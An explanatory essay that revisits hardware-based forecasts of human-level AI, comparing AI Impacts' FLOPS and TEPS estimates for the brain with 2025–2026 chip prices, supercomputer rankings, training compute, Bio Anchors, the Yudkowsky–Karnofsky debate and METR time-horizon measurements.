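A machine that matches the brain needs arithmetic, communication and storage. AI Impacts warned against adding up their separate costs, because a machine bought for its TEPS also comes with FLOPS. The date for human-level hardware therefore depends on whichever requirement costs the most. Slow secondary storage looked like a trivial expense in 2015. At $30 a terabyte, the 10 to 100 terabytes that the group allowed for a brain's contents would cost $300 to $3,000. However, a simulation has to keep its synapses in much faster memory.

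### The 2017 formula

In December 2017 AI Impacts combined its figures in a single formula:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

T is the number of years until human-level hardware arrives. H is the number of FLOPS that a dollar must buy for a brain-sized computer to cost $100 an hour, and C is the number that a dollar bought in 2017. R is the factor by which C grows each year. After T years a dollar buys C × R^T FLOPS, and the formula gives the T at which this equals H.

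To calculate H, the group started from its TEPS-based estimate of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for the brain. A computer that lasts three years and costs $100 an hour costs $2.6 million to buy, so a dollar has to buy 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS. In 2017 a dollar bought 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹. The group set R between 1.16 and 1.78, which correspond to a tenfold improvement every sixteen years and every four years. The extreme results were:

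- Earliest: log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 30 × 10⁹) = −14 years
- Latest: log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.3 × 10⁹) = 41 years

This range runs from about 2003 to 2058. Both ends use the slow growth rate, because slower growth makes a past crossing earlier and a future one later. At the fast rate, the same inputs give −3 to 11 years, or roughly 2014 to 2028.

AI Impacts cautioned that the widths of these intervals "don't necessarily mean a lot", since it had combined several loose ranges. A calculation using full probability distributions instead of end points gave −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of brain estimates. The group weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider one at 40%. It gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. If the 45% is spread evenly over the years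 to 2040, the chance that the hardware exists reaches 50% in about 2027.

AI Impacts now thought that hardware prices were falling more slowly, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and treated a tenfold fall every four years as the longer-term record. It did not rework the TEPS forecast using the slower rate. Since costs were 47 to 1,700 times too high in 2015, doing so moves the forecast from the 2020s to between 2032 and 2067.

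### Arithmetic got cheaper almost on schedule

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Epoch calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar for 16-bit numbers, which is within the range of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ that AI Impacts set for H. Epoch also found that computing capacity per dollar had grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 13 × 10¹⁰, the top of the range.

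If hardware lasts three years, the 2025 price works out to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per FLOPS-hour. At that price, enough hardware to match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain costs about $4 an hour, and enough to match AI Impacts' range costs about $4 to $150 an hour. The simplest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three emulations needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, which costs about $430 an hour. If prices keep falling at Epoch's rate, the cost of that emulation will reach $100 an hour in about 2029, two years later than Grace forecast.

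These costs are about 230 times lower than Grace's in April 2015. The four-year trend implied a fall of about 470 times, so she was off by only a factor of two after more than ten years. However, some of the fall comes from a difference in what was measured, because Epoch's figure is for low-precision arithmetic on specialised chips. In Epoch's more consistent comparison of two Nvidia chips, the recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, an improvement of tenfold about every six years. That is slower than the rate AI Impacts used in 2015, but much faster than the one it adopted in 2017.

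Trends measured over short periods can be very misleading. Epoch found that price-performance grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. At 6% a year, a tenfold improvement would have taken about forty years.

Several things could change the comparison with H:

- **What the price covers.** Epoch counts the chip or module, without the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. For Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.
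- **Peak speed.** Epoch uses the speeds on specification sheets, and real programs can run much more slowly.
- **Precision.** Dividing by 16 assumes that a chip's speed changes in exact proportion to the width of its numbers, which is only roughly true. AI Impacts' brain estimate came from supercomputer scores that use 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing by 64 gives 2 × 10¹⁰, which is still inside the range, while the 8-bit operations that Carlsmith thought sufficient give almost 2 × 10¹¹, which is above it.
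- **Inflation.** Epoch's prices are in 2025 dollars. An hour of work that cost $100 in 2017 would cost about $130 in those dollars, so inflation makes parity slightly easier to reach.

At the low end of AI Impacts' range, today's chips exceed the requirement by a factor of more than 20, and servers, electricity and imperfect efficiency are unlikely to use up all of that margin. At the high end there is no margin, so any of the three could determine whether the requirement is met. Measured in FLOPS, human-level hardware has therefore arrived by the central estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith and by much of AI Impacts' range, but not by estimates for detailed emulation. AI Impacts' 2017 odds look reasonable, if a little late, since the group left a 25% chance of a date after 2040.

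If cost doesn't matter, the largest supercomputers have passed AI Impacts' entire range. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports a score of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for LineShine, over six times the top of the range. LineShine also led a second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, which spends much more of its time fetching data, with a score of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, 1% of its score on the first test.

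### Communication did not

The Graph 500 record has risen much more slowly. NVIDIA took first place on the November 2025 list with 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 of its H100 processors in a Dallas data centre owned by the cloud company CoreWeave. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Japan's Fugaku, the previous leader, dropped to second.

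The new record falls in the upper part of AI Impacts' range for the brain, 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia had already passed the bottom of that range in 2014, so in TEPS the question was always more about price than about whether any machine could reach the range. The benchmark's weaknesses also apply to the new record.

NVIDIA doesn't give a price for the cluster, although it claims three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry in the top ten. At Epoch AI's prices for an H100, $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, the processors alone would cost $213 million to $246 million. Sequoia cost about $250 million and searched a graph of the same size, so the two are unusually easy to compare. The cluster came eleven years later and was 17 times as fast for a similar price. The four-year trend implied that TEPS per dollar would improve about 560 times over those years.

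Over the five-year lifetime that AI Impacts assumes for hardware, the H100s cost $0.012 to $0.014 per GTEPS-hour. Matching the low estimate for the brain then costs about $210 to $250 an hour, and matching the high one costs about $7,600 to $8,800. Even the lowest figure from Lennie's energy budget, 14 trillion TEPS, would cost over $160 an hour to match. These figures leave out servers, networking and electricity. Communication equal to the brain's therefore still costs more than a person paid $100 an hour, and the early part of Grace's forecast, from 2022, has failed.

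Her mistake was to assume that TEPS would get cheaper as fast as FLOPS. On the American supercomputer Frontier, TEPS lag far behind FLOPS. Frontier is one of five machines that exceed 10¹⁸ FLOPS (TOP500, 2026), but its score on the June 2025 Graph500 list is only 29,655 GTEPS. That is less than 0.03 GTEPS per TFLOPS, compared with 1 to 2 for the leading machines of 2014. Software probably explains part of the gap, since Frontier ran a search program derived from that of Fugaku, which, unlike Frontier, has no graphics processors. NVIDIA had to redesign how its processors exchange messages to get the record. In June 2025 the Dallas site had scored 126,815 GTEPS with 512 nodes, and five months later about twice as many nodes of the same kind scored more than three times as much.

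Small machines can produce TEPS far more cheaply, but only on small graphs. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks computers by energy efficiency, includes a single machine in Changsha that reaches 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts. Ten of them would nominally match the low estimate for the brain on 830 watts. But the machine's graph has only 67 million nodes and about a billion edges, while the brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. Adding up the scores of separate machines also leaves out the traffic between them, which is what AI Impacts wanted to measure. The group made the same point about laptops in 2015.

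Memory remains a constraint even for the record holder. According to the June 2025 list, the 512 nodes in Dallas have about 1.4 petabytes in total. Twice as many nodes would have about 2.8 petabytes, just under the minimum of 2.9 for storing the brain's synapses.

Between Sequoia and the H100 cluster, TEPS per dollar improved tenfold about every eight or nine years. This trend is weak because it rests on only two machines, and the comparison favours the newer one by including only its processors in the cost. If the rate continues, hardware that matches the brain's TEPS would cost $100 an hour in about 2029 on the low estimate and about 2042 on the high one. Grace expected the high estimate to reach that price around 2029.

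## Does matching the brain's computing power predict matching its abilities?

By several estimates of the brain, hardware that matches it in FLOPS already costs less than a person. To get from there to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to reason roughly like this:

1. The brain's abilities require a certain amount of computation.
2. When that much computation is affordable, people will have software that uses it about as well as the brain does, or will have it soon afterwards.
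3. Human-level AI is therefore disproportionately likely to arrive around that date.

AI Impacts never relied heavily on the assumption that matching the brain's computing power predicts matching its abilities. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, objected that forecasts based on this assumption treat hardware and software as two separate thresholds, when more of one can often make up for less of the other. In Go, for example, MoGo running 64 simulations could match the weaker program FatMan running 1,024.

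Grace pictured the combinations of hardware and software that would produce human-level AI as a curve, which economists would call an indifference curve. The human brain is one point on it. Engineers will need less hardware than a brain if they write better software than evolution did, and more if their software is worse.

How well hardware parity with the brain predicts human-level AI depends on how far software improvements reduce the hardware needed. If even a huge improvement reduces it only a little, almost every route to human-level AI needs about as much computing power as the brain, and the parity date is a good guide. The date is of little use if a small improvement reduces it a lot. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and concluded that the chance of human-level AI around parity was only "moderately elevated".

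In chess, better software can make up for much slower hardware. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish running on a 1994 personal computer chip is at least as strong as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But chess programs built on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, lose more of their strength on slow hardware. Grace thought machines had mastered chess with far less hardware than a brain because the brain did not evolve to play it. She added that the brain did not obviously evolve to do AI research either, so machines might also automate that before their hardware matches the brain's computing power.

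The curve may be too simple. AI Impacts' *Research topic* lists several ways it could fail, including that performance might depend strongly on other things, such as available training data. The group also did not know how much extra hardware would improve an AI. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out that if performance rises faster than cost, a machine a thousand times as expensive as a person might do more than a thousand times as much. The machine would then be worth buying before hardware that matches a single brain could be had for a person's wage.

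Grace wrote that if the world had certainly passed parity without incident, that would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. By 2017 AI Impacts thought parity might already have happened, and took this as "some evidence" against hardware mattering far more than software.

### Software, and the cost of training it

The simplest objection is that hardware as powerful as a brain does nothing without the right software. Moravec argued in the 1990s that machines' abilities had improved about as fast as researchers got access to faster computers, so software would keep up with hardware. His argument is about the pace of improvement, and it could be true even if human-level ability needed a hundred times more computing power than a brain has, or a hundred times less.

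Carlsmith made the objection more specific by pointing out that modern AI systems learn their abilities, and that training a system means running it a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go against itself. Hardware that can run a human-level system may therefore be far too weak to create one. Carlsmith added that training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes the computation needed for training quantifies part of the software problem.

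His colleague Ajeya Cotra built such a forecast for Open Philanthropy in 2020, known as Bio Anchors. In its central version, she used the brain's FLOPS to estimate how large a human-level model might be, and the model's size to estimate how many examples it would need to learn from. Multiplying the two gives the training compute in FLOP. The total is larger if the model has to learn tasks that last for days or years, because each example then takes longer. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that total, given falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. She combined this version with other anchors, the most extreme of which was the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history.

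Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander judges that most of her assumptions held up but that her central date was about twenty years too late. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the inputs against data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, as did Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

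Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, largely based on one study of image classifiers, but the real figure was closer to 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Crox found that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when it uses the newer figures.

These growth rates also make the brain estimate matter less. In Grace's 2015 calculation, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOPS moved the date by four years. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error in the amount required moves the date by about one year. Alexander found that Cotra's choice among very different anchors hardly affected the result because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out, though he could not tell whether this was due to sound method or luck.

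### Do brains and computers use computation alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thought the whole approach was misguided. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. The brain provides a single data point about the third, and it concerns evolution's methods, which are nothing like an engineer's.

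Yudkowsky's best-known example is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more sensible only because people know less about how they use it.

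Yudkowsky expected a difference because neurons are much slower than chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to finish a quick act of perception in no more than about 100 steps, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in sequence, but a slow parallel machine cannot in general imitate fast sequential work. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations than the brain uses, though not about when anyone would learn to build one.

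Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Cotra's calculation was better read as a soft upper bound, because once developers can afford to reach human-level AI by brute force, somebody will probably do so or find a cheaper way. He said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if machines had begun to see and to recognise speech as their power use approached the brain's. He thought computation did have such a record, and he saw more reason to expect engineers to match evolution at using computation than at using energy.

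The bound holds only if brute force works, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to it was a strong contender. Karnofsky did better on this point. Alexander finds that the relationships between compute and performance have mostly held. The largest surprise, he finds, was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering, which he doesn't count as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was right, though, that the 2050s were too late an estimate.

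His argument does more damage to AI Impacts' calculation than to Cotra's, which at least describes a way to make the software and estimates its cost. A calculation based only on running costs fills in neither of his unknown graphs. Karnofsky's defence doesn't solve this problem, because being able to afford to run a mind doesn't give anyone a brute-force way to build one.

### Could one gaming card be enough?

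If Yudkowsky was right about efficiency, a machine could match the brain's abilities with fewer FLOPS than the brain has. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough. He started from Carlsmith's estimate of spikes through synapses but cut the top of the range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ per second, and treated 10¹⁴ FLOPS as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOPS.

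Byrnes expected programmers to implement the brain's algorithms more compactly than the brain does. If a group of 100 neurons works as one functional unit, a program can compute what the unit does without simulating 100 neurons. He also guessed that two passes through GPT-3 accomplish about as much as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds, using a tenth as many operations.

Readers disputed this in the comments. One accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ events per second but pointed out that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense version would consist mostly of zeros. By the commenter's figures, updating the dense version's 10¹⁵ connections 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOPS. The card would also have to fetch about a byte for each useful operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, but it can fetch only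 about 10¹², so fetching the data alone would require 100 cards.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, thought that 17 of Nvidia's H100 processors could do the arithmetic. But storing the strengths of 68 trillion connections at a byte each would take 68 terabytes, so he raised his estimate to about 960 processors, costing perhaps $50 million.

Byrnes replied that these figures assume a machine has to copy the brain's wiring. The dispute is again about emulating the brain versus matching its function, and the commenters' numbers are good evidence only about emulation. Even for emulation, the memory problem may be less expensive than it looks. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a 2021 graphics processor could do the arithmetic for one brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand of them could hold the network and run a thousand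 copies of it at once. Memory therefore sets the size of the smallest useful machine, but the hardware cost per copy stays near that of one processor. Moving the data would still use far more energy than a brain does.

### A lifetime of computation

Training compute gives a different test of parity. A person takes decades to acquire an adult's abilities, so one can ask how much computation a brain does in that time. *On AI and Compute* discusses a proposal by a researcher named Carey, who considered it an important milestone when AI projects could afford 18 years' worth. Thirty years at AI Impacts' TEPS-based rate comes to:

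- 30 years ≈ 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds
- 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds × 0.9 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the whole range. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the brain would perform 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty years, and training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much.

Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, when GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the largest runs entered AI Impacts' range in about 2023 and exceeded it in about 2025, which fits the arrival of capable AI fairly well. But unlike a language model, a child doesn't start from random numbers, and learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the amount of language a model is trained on. The lifetime figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed,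 and nobody knows how to convert that into FLOP.

### The cost of running a model

Running a trained model takes much less. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about 2 FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter that the model uses. Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use only some of their parameters for any one token. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, puts human conversation at 100 to 300 words a minute, which at two tokens a word is about 3 to 10 tokens a second, and gives 30 tokens a second as a typical speed for a model. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token:

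2 FLOP × 100 billion parameters × 30 tokens per second = 6 × 10¹² FLOPS

This is a fifth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's, and less than a thousandth of the low end of AI Impacts' range. A model ten times as large would need only about a sixteenth of the computing power Carlsmith thought sufficient.

Counting only arithmetic operations makes running a model look easier than it is. A chip that serves one user has to fetch all the active parameters from memory for every token, so it spends most of its time waiting. Companies run many conversations together to avoid this waste. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares hardware for running AI by its memory and the communication between its chips as well as its FLOPS, which is close to what AI Impacts argued for in 2015.

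The model also does less than a brain. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of a driver who hears an odd rumble from one wheel and wonders what it is. The driver's brain has picked that question out of many sights and sounds, whereas a language model starts work only after somebody has typed the question.

### What the models can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander wrote that models were working through tasks that take people hours and would soon reach tasks that take a full day. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*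 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

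The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while plausible errors in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

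Machines can do many valuable tasks that take skilled people hours, even though they can't do everything a brain does. They do these tasks with fewer FLOPS than most estimates give for the brain, as Grace's remark about chess and AI research suggested they might.

### How much of this is due to cheap hardware?

Parity in FLOPS and highly capable AI arrived within a few years of each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems that matching the brain's computing power predicts matching its abilities, because the parity dates Grace calculated in 2015 ranged from 2009 to 2055, and capable AI was likely to coincide with one of them.

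The cost of running a model is also evidence against a simple link between computing power and ability. At Grace's 2015 prices, the 6 × 10¹² FLOPS needed to run a strong language model cost about 60 cents an hour, so the computing power was affordable a decade before anyone had such a model. But nobody could easily afford the training. At the same prices, a training run of Grok 4's size would have cost about $14 billion. At the end of 2025 it cost about $56 million, counting only chips running at full speed.

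Falling prices clearly helped, but other things grew faster. The 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.0 |
| Bigger budgets and longer training runs | 2.4 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 |

The last figure is Epoch AI's 49% a year since 2023, and the middle one is the rest of the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for about a sixth of the total. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. The table doesn't include training data, and developers had far more of it than a person encounters in a lifetime.

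This breakdown probably understates hardware's contribution. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which cheap computing makes possible, and some algorithms are worthwhile only on large machines. AI Impacts had listed whether hardware progress drives software progress as a question to investigate, and suggested asking researchers what they had noticed. If the influence is strong, Moravec was largely right that computing power sets the pace of progress. That still would not mean that abilities arrive when hardware matches the brain's FLOPS, since steady growth in computing would bring such hardware and capable AI within a decade or two of each other even if neither depended on the other.

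Some forecasters now start from the measured speed of AI research instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough in 2027 for a developer to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. They shortened their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup.
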